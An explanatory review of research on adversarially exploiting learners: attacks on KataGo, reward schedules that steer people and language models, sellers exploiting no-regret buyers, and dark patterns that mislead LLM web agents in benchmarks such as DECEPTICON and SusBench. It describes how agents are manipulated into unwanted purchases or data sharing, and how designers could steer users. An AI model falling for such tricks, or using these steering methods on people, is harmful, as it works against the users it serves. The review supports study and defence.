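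Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They judged programs by standards short of perfect play, one of which was that a program should not lose through a mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. They also measured how much computing power a successful attack took and how quickly extra search helped the defender.

| Version of KataGo or defence | Attack wins at 4,096 visits | Attack wins at 65,536 visits | Attack's training cost as a share of the defender's |
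|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on looped positions, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Trained on looped positions, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Different network design | – | 78% | 467% |

These figures include the compute used to train any earlier adversary that the attack built on. Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10% of KataGo's training compute, rather than 14%, because their estimate of that training compute is higher.

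#### More looped positions

By December 2023, KataGo had been training on looped positions for a year, but a new cyclic adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary found an attack that did not use loops. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones in a position where it would then need to capture one back. The recapture was illegal because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, so the adversary could revive a group that had seemed dead. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but did worse when KataGo searched more.

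Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack no longer won any games. The researchers then trained another adversary, starting from the adversary that had won 47% of its games the year before. After 293 more days of V100 GPU time, the new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. It won by making KataGo form larger, longer loops.

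The May version is not necessarily easier to beat than the December one. Tseng and colleagues think the December attack may have settled on an unusually narrow kind of loop that was hard to improve. At 65,536 visits, their new adversary also beat the December version 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the adversary trained to beat that version.

#### Repeated attack and defence

The second defence applied the min-max idea behind adversarial training in rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained to beat the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

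With moderate search, each defender learned to beat the previous adversary more than 95% of the time. But after nine rounds, the latest adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All the adversaries used loops, and they differed in ways that would hardly matter to a person who had learned to escape one, such as the size of the group inside the loop.

Two adversaries that had not taken part in the earlier rounds won 81% and 91% of games against the final defender at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, so the training provided some protection against unfamiliar attacks. It also seems to have somewhat weakened the defender's ordinary play, because the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games.

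Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that this defence could eventually work if there were ways to find varied attacks using less computing power.

#### A different network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that this design might lead the network to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones. The researchers trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players with heavy search.

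The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against this transformer-based program at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional design. But the new program had much less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper transformer might do better. They consider self-play a likely cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about loops.

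### Objections

Wang and colleagues could play a million games against a version of KataGo that never changed, and could run its network whenever they liked. Attackers do not usually have this much access. It is realistic for an open-source program, but less so for one that a company keeps on its own servers. Wang and colleagues needed the access to find the weakness, but Pelrine did not need it to exploit the weakness afterwards. People have also used the attack successfully against FineArt, a Go program whose code is not public. A program that kept learning from its losses would be a harder target, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this as a possible defence.

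Loops like these hardly ever occur in normal play, but the cyclic adversary reaches them from an empty board through legal moves, with KataGo choosing its own replies. Their rarity would be a serious objection if the attackers had set up the position themselves. Li-Cheng Lan and colleagues did something closer to that in 2022, when they made KataGo play badly by adding two moves to a position, which an opponent in a real game cannot do. The rarity of loops explains why professionals could use KataGo for years without exploiting this weakness, but it offers no protection once an opponent knows how to create them.

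All this evidence comes from one game, which is the hardest objection to answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The robot experiments show that adversarial policies can work elsewhere, but only against weaker players. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) found weaknesses in trained players of a football video game, but by searching for bad starting situations rather than training an opponent.

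Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust program. The best programs are far better than people, an adversary has only a few hundred moves to choose from, and playing well does not inherently conflict with being hard to exploit. Failures of defences in Go are therefore a good reason to be pessimistic about defences in messier settings. But Go is also convenient for attackers, who can simulate the game perfectly, play as many times as their compute allows, and always know whether they have won. An attacker of a system that deals with people or markets would often have none of these advantages.

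Other training methods may also produce less exploitable players. Programs that approximate an equilibrium more directly have beaten professionals at poker, and a related approach has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Neither Go study tested such a method, so the failures may be partly due to how current Go programs are trained.

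## Steering a learner through the rewards it receives

An adversary can exploit learning itself, although Tseng and colleagues suggested that a Go program might be harder to exploit if it kept learning from its losses. A learner tends to repeat choices that were rewarded, so an adversary who decides when each option is rewarded can influence the learner's next choice without changing the options.

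Suppose a learner chooses between A and B on each of 20 trials. It starts with A, repeats any choice that earns a reward, and switches after any choice that doesn't. Before each choice, an adversary decides whether to place a reward on A, B, both or neither. The adversary tries to make the learner choose A as often as possible, but must place exactly five rewards on each option.

| Trials | Learner's choice | Rewards on A | Rewards on B |
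|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | A | 5 | 0 |
| 6, 8, 10, … 20 | A | 0 | 5 |
| 7, 9, 11, … 19 | B | 0 | 0 |

The adversary rewards A on the first five trials, so the learner stays with it. The learner then finds no more rewards and alternates between the two options. The adversary places B's rewards on trials 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, when the learner chooses A and misses them. The learner chooses A 13 times, compared with about ten if the rewards fell at random. No schedule can produce more choices of A, because only five choices of A can earn a reward and the learner alternates on the other 15 trials.

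A longer memory can make a learner easier to steer. Suppose the learner instead chooses whichever option has given more reward in total so far. The adversary can reward A on trials 1 to 5 and B on trials 16 to 20. A stays ahead until the last trial is over, so the learner chooses it all 20 times. Choosing by coin toss would protect the learner from both schedules, just as it protects the agent from the foe in the red room.

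### Training an adversary on a model of the learner

People don't follow such simple rules, so an adversary first has to find out how they respond to rewards. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a small recurrent neural network on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, so that it could predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network has an internal state that it updates after every trial, and this state summarises the person's choices and rewards so far.
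2. They stopped training the network and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary received the network's internal state, set the next rewards, and earned a point whenever the network made the choice that the adversary wanted.
3. They ran the adversary on new people. The network no longer made choices but kept track of each person's history, which the adversary used to decide the next rewards.

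The network stood in for people in the second step because the adversary needed far more practice than volunteers could provide.

The main task was a longer version of the 20-trial example. People chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face when their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had set this task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, for a competition to design the reward schedule that would most bias people's choices.

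The new participants chose the adversary's target on 70% of trials, although both squares had the same number of rewards. In simulations, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the learner had settled on it, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on trials when the learner was unlikely to choose that square. It also rewarded the target less often, to save rewards for later. If the learner began choosing the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

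The success of these tactics depended heavily on the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network that imitated people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained on the human data reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from tailoring the adversary to the particular learner, and only a small part from general tricks such as rewarding the target early.

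The adversary did better against the imitation network (76.4%) than against people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the records. They also point out that the method has a general weakness, because an adversary may create situations that never came up in the ordinary data, where the network predicts poorly.

They used the same method on two other tasks.

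| Task | People in the training data | New people tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target on an average trial, against an assumed 50% |
| Press or hold back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | 232 | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned more than a random partner |

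In the second task, people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the 350 shapes, 90% of which were the common kind, and had no access to people's responses. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but didn't bunch them together, which would probably have made people more careful. Two extra errors is a small effect, though the adversary had very little control over the task.

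In the trust game, a person receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and decides how many to give to a trustee. The experimenter triples the gift, and the trustee decides what share of it to return. An adversary that played the trustee to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once it had gained people's trust, and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, which tried to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than either the selfish adversary or a trustee who repaid at random.

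Each smiley face or unit in the trust game was worth only one cent. People might explore more when there is more to gain, so the 70% may not hold for decisions with higher stakes.

The competition's results, published in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), also favour schedules based on a model of the learner. According to Technion UK's summary (2025), mathematical models influence people's decisions more effectively than psychological intuition does.

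#### Who is easy to steer

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied how adversarial schedules affect people in the first two tasks, using networks with only four units, small enough to analyse directly. They calculated where a person's preference would settle if a choice kept going unrewarded. Under adversarial schedules, this point moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, from one side of indifference to the other. The researchers think the adversary changes how a person responds to rewards in general, not just one choice at a time.

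People's ordinary behaviour also predicted how easily the adversary could steer them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options beforehand. George and colleagues propose an audit that fits a small network to each user's activity and flags unusual drift. The audit might work, but it could also flag people whose preferences changed because a product improved. A company could also use people's ordinary behaviour to identify the users who are easiest to steer.

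### Language models in the same tasks

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the method on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. They replaced the two squares with two planets where a space explorer might find gold. The models' weights stayed the same, but each prompt listed the earlier choices and their rewards, so a model could still learn from them.

In ordinary play, each planet gave a reward 25% of the time. GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 explored briefly, found a reward, and then mostly kept choosing the same planet. After an unrewarded choice, people switched planets about 40 percentage points more often than these three models did, and about 13 points more often than GPT-3.5 did.

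This rigidity did not reduce the models' rewards in ordinary play. When both planets are equally likely to give a reward, every strategy, including never switching, earns 25 rewards per 100 trials on average. But an adversary can exploit the rigidity easily, because a few early rewards on the target are enough to make the model keep choosing it and miss the rewards on the other planet.

| Learner | Target chosen, ordinary play | Target chosen, with adversary |
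|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |
| People (Dezfouli and colleagues) | 50% (assumed) | 70% |

In ordinary play, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose the same planet almost every time within a run, although their averages across runs look balanced. The adversary therefore mainly had to make sure that this planet was the target. GPT-3.5 was harder to keep on the target because it began to try the other planet when the target's rewards ran out.

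In the trust game, GPT-3.5 was the easiest to exploit. The selfish adversary earned 377 units from it and 273 from people, because both kept investing after low repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than 10 of their 20 units per round, and the adversary earned less than they did. Gemini-1.5 finished with 224 units, only 24 more than it would have kept by investing nothing over the ten rounds, while the adversary earned 205.

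Caution also reduced earnings with the fair adversary. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 gradually invested less even when repayments were moderate, so both sides earned less than they could have. Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-3.5's willingness to explore protected it from steering in the first task but exposed it to exploitation in the second. That may be right, but continuing to invest in someone who has stopped repaying looks more like a failure to learn than exploration.

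All four models have been superseded, so the percentages probably have little bearing on current ones. The link between rigidity and steering should remain relevant for longer, because it appears in the 20-trial example, which uses no language model.

### Learners with no regret

Economists and computer scientists often judge a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by choosing the best single option every time. Write r(i, t) for what option i would have paid on trial t, and iₜ for the option that the learner chose. Over T trials,

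regret = max over i of [ r(i, 1) + … + r(i, T) ] − [ r(i₁, 1) + … + r(i_T, T) ].

A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret per trial shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the rewards.

A learner can have low regret and still be steered. Each learner in the 20-trial example earned five rewards. It would also have earned five by always choosing A or always choosing B, so its regret was zero. Someone who knew the schedule could have collected all ten rewards, but regret is measured only against fixed choices.

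Many popular no-regret algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an option whose total reward so far is well below another's. More exactly, if an option's total trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, the algorithm chooses that option with probability at most γ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. An adversary can exploit such a learner by giving an option high rewards early on, because the learner will keep choosing it long after the rewards stop.

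#### Free now, expensive later

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) worked out what a seller could gain by steering a buyer who uses a no-regret learning algorithm. Their motivating example was search advertising, where earlier research had found that most bidders on Bing behaved much like no-regret learners.

In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, a seller who charges the same price in every round can earn at most 300 on average, and prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all achieve this.

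Now suppose that the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and buys as long as buying has a positive total:

- When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by buying, and buys throughout.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The total reaches zero only at the very end, so the buyer again buys throughout.
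- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4 each time. The total reaches zero at round 800, and the buyer stops.

From round 601 to round 800 the buyer always buys, which earns the seller 200. In the last 400 rounds the buyer buys half the time, which earns another 200. The total is 400, a third more than any fixed price would bring. By offering more bids, the seller could get close to 600, the item's full value to the buyer.

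Continuing to buy at a loss may be reasonable because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, the buyer cannot know whether the high price is permanent or a brief anomaly. A buyer who never bids more than the item is worth is safer but can still lose out. In the same example, the seller can earn 350 from such a buyer by starting with a high price and lowering it later.

Braverman and colleagues also designed a no-regret learner that removes the seller's advantage. It compares its earnings with what it would have earned by acting as if the item were worth less. When the item is worth 1/2, for example, the buyer would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when the item was worth 1/4. Against this learner, the seller can earn no more than it would by setting a fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round.

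#### Swap regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to other games. They compare a player's earnings with the Stackelberg value, the most the player could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the other side choose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, a player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. In some games, the player can earn more than this value against a mean-based learner with at least three options.

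In a small game that illustrates this steering, the opponent plays red or blue, and the learner chooses A, B or C. Each cell of the payoff table gives the learner's payoff and then the opponent's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Blue | −1, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 1 |

The opponent gains only when she plays blue and the learner chooses C. If she announced her mix in advance, C would be a best reply only if she played red at least half the time. Playing red that often would earn her nothing on average, so the Stackelberg value is zero.

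Suppose instead that she plays red for 50 rounds and then blue for 50, against a learner that starts with A and follows the highest total. The learner chooses A until A's total has risen to 5 and fallen back to zero, about five rounds into the blue phase. B is now the best choice, but its total is about −45 because of the red phase. The learner therefore chooses C for about 45 rounds, and the opponent earns 1 in each of them.

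The learner finishes with a total reward of about zero. No single option would have done better over all the rounds, so it has almost no regret. But if it had chosen B every time it chose C, it would have received about 45 more. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by calculating, for each option, how much more reward another option would have given in the rounds when the learner chose the first.

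Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing a learner with no swap regret can average at most the Stackelberg value per round, plus an amount that becomes negligible as the game continues. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two options. Designers can give a learner this protection by using a standard method that converts any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret.

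A no-swap-regret guarantee would not have helped people choose between the two squares. Both carried 25 rewards, so someone who chose the target every time would have had no regret and no swap regret. The guarantee limits how much an opponent can gain from a learner's mistakes, but picking one of two equally good options is not a mistake. A learner needs another goal to resist this kind of steering, such as finding rewards that it would miss by staying with one option.

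Another possible defence is to give up a little performance on purpose. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes a learner that sets a regret budget and stays within it while acting against an opponent who may be exploring how it behaves.

### How hard it is to plan the best schedule

An adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may still struggle to find the best way to exploit it. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that, in general, no efficient method can guarantee a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's. The proof covers a wide class of mean-based learners and assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Planning is much easier in zero-sum games, where the adversary can make the best reply to the learner's current mix of choices in each round and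 fall short of the best plan by no more than the learner's regret.

The hardness result offers little protection in practice. It concerns the worst case, and the games in the proof are built to encode a hard graph problem. An adversary also doesn't need a near-optimal plan. The seller in the auction example needed only two prices, and the adversary that steered people to one square found its tactics by trial and error.

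## Interfaces that steer software agents

The adversary in the two-squares task decided when each choice earned a reward. A web designer can steer visitors through their habits, without changing what any option is worth. People keep default settings, look first at whatever stands out, and click the button that closes a pop-up. These habits save time on an honestly designed page, but a designer can exploit them by making the most expensive delivery option the default or by making a pop-up's large button start a subscription. Software agents that browse and shop for people now encounter the same pages.

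A nudge, or change in presentation, may well help whoever follows it. But a dark pattern is an interface design meant to steer users into actions they did not intend, such as a pre-ticked insurance box on a travel site. Consumer-protection agencies from several countries found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the sites and apps they examined in 2024, as Ersoy, Lee and colleagues report in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026).

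### Nudges in a game with hidden prizes

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares language models with people using a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths designed for human players. The player picks one of several baskets. Each basket holds up to ten prizes of each type, and the point values of the prize types add up to 30. The player can see these values, but must usually spend 2 points to uncover how many prizes of one type a basket holds. Picking at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns about 184.

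In the default nudge, the game offers the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth, and the player accepts or declines. Suppose basket A holds four 20-point prizes and eight 10-point prizes, and basket B holds seven 20-point prizes and four 10-point prizes. The game offers A because it has 12 prizes to B's 11, but A is worth 160 points and B is worth 180. Choosing the offer this way is a form of tallying, so it is most reliable when the prizes have similar values.

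People ended up with the default basket in 88% of rounds when the game offered it and 51% when the game did not. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku accepted it every time it was offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted it about 90% of the time, close to the human rate.

Always accepting the default was a good policy in this game. The offer raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. Four models had the same average, 179.54, presumably because they accepted every offer and paid for no information. Accepting every default works well when whoever sets the defaults means to help, but it also lets that person limit how much the agent earns.

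The suggestions were less helpful. At the start of some rounds, the game recommended a randomly chosen basket and uncovered its largest number for free. People took the recommended basket 37% of the time, while the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, the same as people. With an early suggestion, it earned at most 159, while people's earnings hardly changed.

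"Hypersensitive" does not describe all of the other results. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, most models switched more often than people, who did so 34% of the time, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini switched only 13% and 15% of the time. Another nudge reduced the points charged for uncovering a number for one prize from 3 to 1. Most models were less likely than people to start with the discounted numbers, but people were better at ignoring the discount when it applied to a prize that was not the most valuable.

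Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. Examples of human play made some models search for information more like people do, but did not remove their sensitivity to nudges. All eight models are now out of date.

#### Nudges that improve choices

Callaway and colleagues had also built a resource-rational model, which assumes that people choose as well as they can given the time and effort that looking and thinking take. It can be used to predict which information would help a player most. In this version of the game, six numbers are visible from the start. Three are random, and the other three are either random, the most extreme in the grid, or the ones that are predicted to raise the player's earnings most under the model.

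People earned 163 points with random numbers, 170 with extreme ones and 174 with those the model chose. Scores for four of the language models rose in the same order. With the model's choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 176 points and o3-mini 180, though several weaker language models still earned far less than people. The method needed no data about how language models behave. A dishonest designer could use the same calculation to find numbers that reduce a player's earnings or favour one basket.

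### DECEPTICON

Nudges in a text game are mild compared with what agents meet on the web. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 700 web tasks that each contain a dark pattern. A hundred use archived copies of real pages. They made the other 600 as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ordinary websites, such as shops and booking services.
2. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro added dark patterns, working from descriptions and pictures in earlier studies.
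3. Another agent attempted each task, to check that it was possible.
4. People checked that each pattern worked, that the task was solvable, and that the pattern did not repeat another. They kept 600 of 1,990 candidates.

The researchers could have used the results of the third step to revise the second and make the patterns stronger, but they ran the cycle only once to avoid fitting the patterns to one agent. A site owner who tested designs on agents until they worked could probably produce stronger patterns than these.

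Each generated task also has a control page without the dark pattern. Agents completed 98.7% to 100% of the control tasks, so the tasks themselves were easy. The table shows how often the patterns worked. For comparison, 200 people attempted a sample of the same tasks without being warned about dark patterns.

| Who did the task | Generated pages | Real pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 71.4% |
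| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with Magnitude | 68.3% | 67.5% |
| o3, with Browser Use | 59.6% | 55.0% |
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% |

Magnitude and Browser Use are programs that connect a language model to a browser. The first four models used a simpler program that the researchers had adapted.

#### Why obstruction and social proof worked best

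Obstruction makes an action that the site owner dislikes needlessly hard, for example by putting a cancellation behind many screens. It worked on agents in 86% to 100% of tasks and on people in 44%. Social proof cites other people's supposed behaviour, for example with a message that 40 shoppers are looking at an item. It worked on agents in 60% to 94% of tasks and on people in 18%.

Cuvin and colleagues suspect that agents follow instructions too readily, including those in an official-looking pop-up. Ersoy and colleagues offer a similar explanation for obstruction. The agents best at completing tasks are quick to clear obstacles, and the quickest way past a pop-up is often the button its designer wants them to press.

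Social proof works like the crowded restaurant in the first section. Popularity is a reasonable sign of quality if the crowd is real, and an agent that has to buy "the best" product may have little other evidence, so some of these choices are only slightly unreasonable. One agent, choosing between two air fryers that both cost $882.90, picked the one that had supposedly been reduced from $1,669.99.

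One agent made a less excusable mistake when asked whether it opposed not allowing a company to share the user's data. It recognised the double negative as a trick and correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", but then answered yes, which allowed the sharing it meant to refuse.

### Whether more capable agents are easier to steer

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. They base this on tests that varied either the size of a model or how much it reasoned before acting.

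| Model and setting | Dark pattern worked | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 43.8% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 58.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 72.6% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 73.7% | 38.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 256 reasoning tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 2,048 | 57.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, up to 16,384 | 71.2% | 26.9% |
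| o3, low effort | 67.2% | 41.8% |
| o3, high effort | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The paper's main text gives slightly lower rates for the smallest Qwen model and the shortest Gemini setting, but the pattern is the same.

The size results have a simpler explanation. An agent that gets lost on the home page never reaches the unwanted insurance at checkout. For the smallest Qwen model, the two percentages add up to 55.5%, so at least 44.5% of its attempts ended with neither outcome. Among attempts that ended with at least one of the two outcomes, the dark pattern worked in at least 79% (43.8/55.5). For the largest model, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 73.7%. These figures do not show that larger models are more easily misled once they reach the pattern.

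A smaller test of open-weight models also reports how often each agent failed outright, so we can check this more directly. The last column excludes those failures.

| Model | Dark pattern worked | Failed outright | Worked, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 12B | 23.3% | 70.0% | 78% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 23.3% | 65.0% | 67% |
| ERNIE 4.5 VL | 46.7% | 40.0% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45.8% | 32.2% | 68% |
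| Qwen3-VL 8B | 65.0% | 15.0% | 76% |
| GLM-4.5V | 65.0% | 10.0% | 72% |

The values in the first column nearly triple from top to bottom, but those in the last column show no trend. Most of the weak agents' apparent resistance seems to come from not getting far enough.

Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four mock websites, and reviewed recordings of 50 runs in which weak agents had failed the task but avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent had got stuck or given up before the pattern could take effect. The two most susceptible agents, Skyvern and BrowserUse, were also among the best at the tasks. But competent agents are not necessarily that susceptible. DoBrowser was about as good when there were no dark patterns, with a success rate of 73%, but fell for only 46% of patterns, compared with 72% for Skyvern.

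The evidence that more reasoning makes agents more susceptible is somewhat stronger. When Gemini's reasoning limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, dark patterns worked more often even though the agent completed fewer tasks, so the increase is unlikely to have come from the agent getting further through them. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible sign that the product was good and bought Air Fryer B. However, o3's results barely changed with reasoning effort.

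GPT-5 also did about eight points better than the older GPT-4o on the generated pages, and about the same on real ones. On balance, the evidence suggests that greater capability did not protect these agents and that long reasoning sometimes made things worse. The agents all used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### Why SusBench found agents and people level

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *SusBench*. They wrote a browser extension that inserts dark patterns into live shopping, food and travel sites as the pages load. Their test has 313 tasks on 55 sites. They gave the tasks to five agents and 29 people, mostly young and well educated, who came to a laboratory for what they thought was a shopping study. Twenty-five of the people believed the patterns came from the websites themselves.

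People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. A statistical test detected no overall difference, but it could easily have missed differences on particular patterns. For example, people rejected preselected options 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 13% of the time, yet even this gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

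People fell for the patterns at similar rates in the two studies, 31% of the generated patterns in DECEPTICON and 32.5% in SusBench. The results for agents differed, but only for some patterns.

| Pattern (share that worked) | DECEPTICON, people | DECEPTICON, agents | SusBench, people | SusBench, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extras or costs added quietly | 55% | 50–86% | 56% | 63–87% |
| Social proof | 18% | 60–94% | 9% | 6–7% |
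| Forced action | 34% | 46–72% | 8% | 8–17% |
| All patterns | 31% | 60–79% | 32.5% | 32–38% |

The first row compares DECEPTICON's "sneaking" tasks with SusBench's "preselection" tasks, which partly overlap. Forced action means that a site appears to require an unrelated step, such as downloading an app, before the user can continue.

The software around the models explains little of the disagreement between DECEPTICON and SusBench. Both benchmarks tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents, though DECEPTICON used only 60 tasks for them. OpenAI's agent fell for 42% of the patterns in DECEPTICON and 36% in SusBench, and Anthropic's fell for 47% and 38%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because SusBench excludes attempts in which the agent never responded to the pattern. Excluding outright failures from DECEPTICON as well raises its figures to 68% for OpenAI's agent and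 64% for Anthropic's.

The difference in tasks probably explains more. In a typical SusBench task, the user asks for a particular jacket in a particular colour and size, and the social proof appears beside a button for an unrequested free trial. An agent that follows its instructions will decline the trial. DECEPTICON includes looser requests, such as buying the best air fryer, and attaches the popularity message to one of the products, so the message is relevant to a choice the user has left to the agent. DECEPTICON also includes obstruction, which worked better on agents than any other pattern, and SusBench has no equivalent pattern.

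If this is right, agents turn down irrelevant offers about as well as people do, but give too much weight to a seller's claims when they have to choose for themselves. Both agents and people do badly when a site adds something without announcing it. The explanation would be easy to test by giving the same agents the same pages with a vague request and then with an exact one.

### What the agent can see

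Some agents see only a screenshot, while others also receive parts of the page's code. In SusBench, each kind of input had its own weakness. For example, pop-up ads with a faint close button misled the two screenshot-only agents about a third of the time. They misled Browser Use, which also reads the code, at most 7% of the time, because the code revealed the button.

The screenshot-only agents avoided 84% of advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, while Browser Use avoided 45% to 69%, depending on the model. Browser Use draws a box around every button before the model sees the page, and in some cases the box left out the small word "Advertisement" printed above the button. An adversary who knows what a popular agent sees can therefore pick a trick suited to that agent.

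Adding screenshots does not reliably help. Ersoy and colleagues compared three agents with and without vision, and all three completed fewer tasks with it. Two became more susceptible to dark patterns and one became less so. The researchers also replaced the words on a pop-up's buttons with pictures of the same words. This did not help the site owner, because a dark pattern works only on an agent that can understand it, and the better agents mostly got confused and failed.

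#### Several patterns at once

A single dark pattern in TrickyArena worked 41% of the time, averaged over six agents. If three patterns each worked independently at that rate, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. In the 2024 review, 67% of real sites and apps used more than one possible dark pattern.

Some patterns that never worked alone worked when combined with others. BrowserUse ignored a political advertisement on a news page until the researchers added three windows that blocked the page. It then opened several windows at once, kept clicking behind them, and clicked the "donate now" button. It was running without screenshots, so it may have lost track of which windows were open. Skyvern avoided a pop-up with guilt-inducing text when it appeared alone, but interacted with it and two other obstacles when all three appeared together.

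The researchers examined only these two cases closely, and just four of their scenarios contained four patterns. Still, the findings suggest that testing dark patterns one at a time, as DECEPTICON does, may understate the risk on a page with several.

### Warnings and guardrails

The easiest defence is to tell the agent about dark patterns. Cuvin and colleagues tried a general warning with definitions and examples. They also tried a guardrail, a second model that monitors the page and identifies the kind of dark pattern present for the agent. The table gives the share of generated tasks in which the pattern worked.

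| Model | No defence | General warning | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 59.6% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 64.1% | 46.6% |

The guardrail figures are too optimistic because the researchers assumed that the second model always recognised the pattern. In a separate test, GPT-5 recognised it at some point in 69% of tasks. If the guardrail helped only in those tasks, and the others were no harder than average, GPT-5's rate would be about 49% (0.69 × 39.4% + 0.31 × 70.8%).

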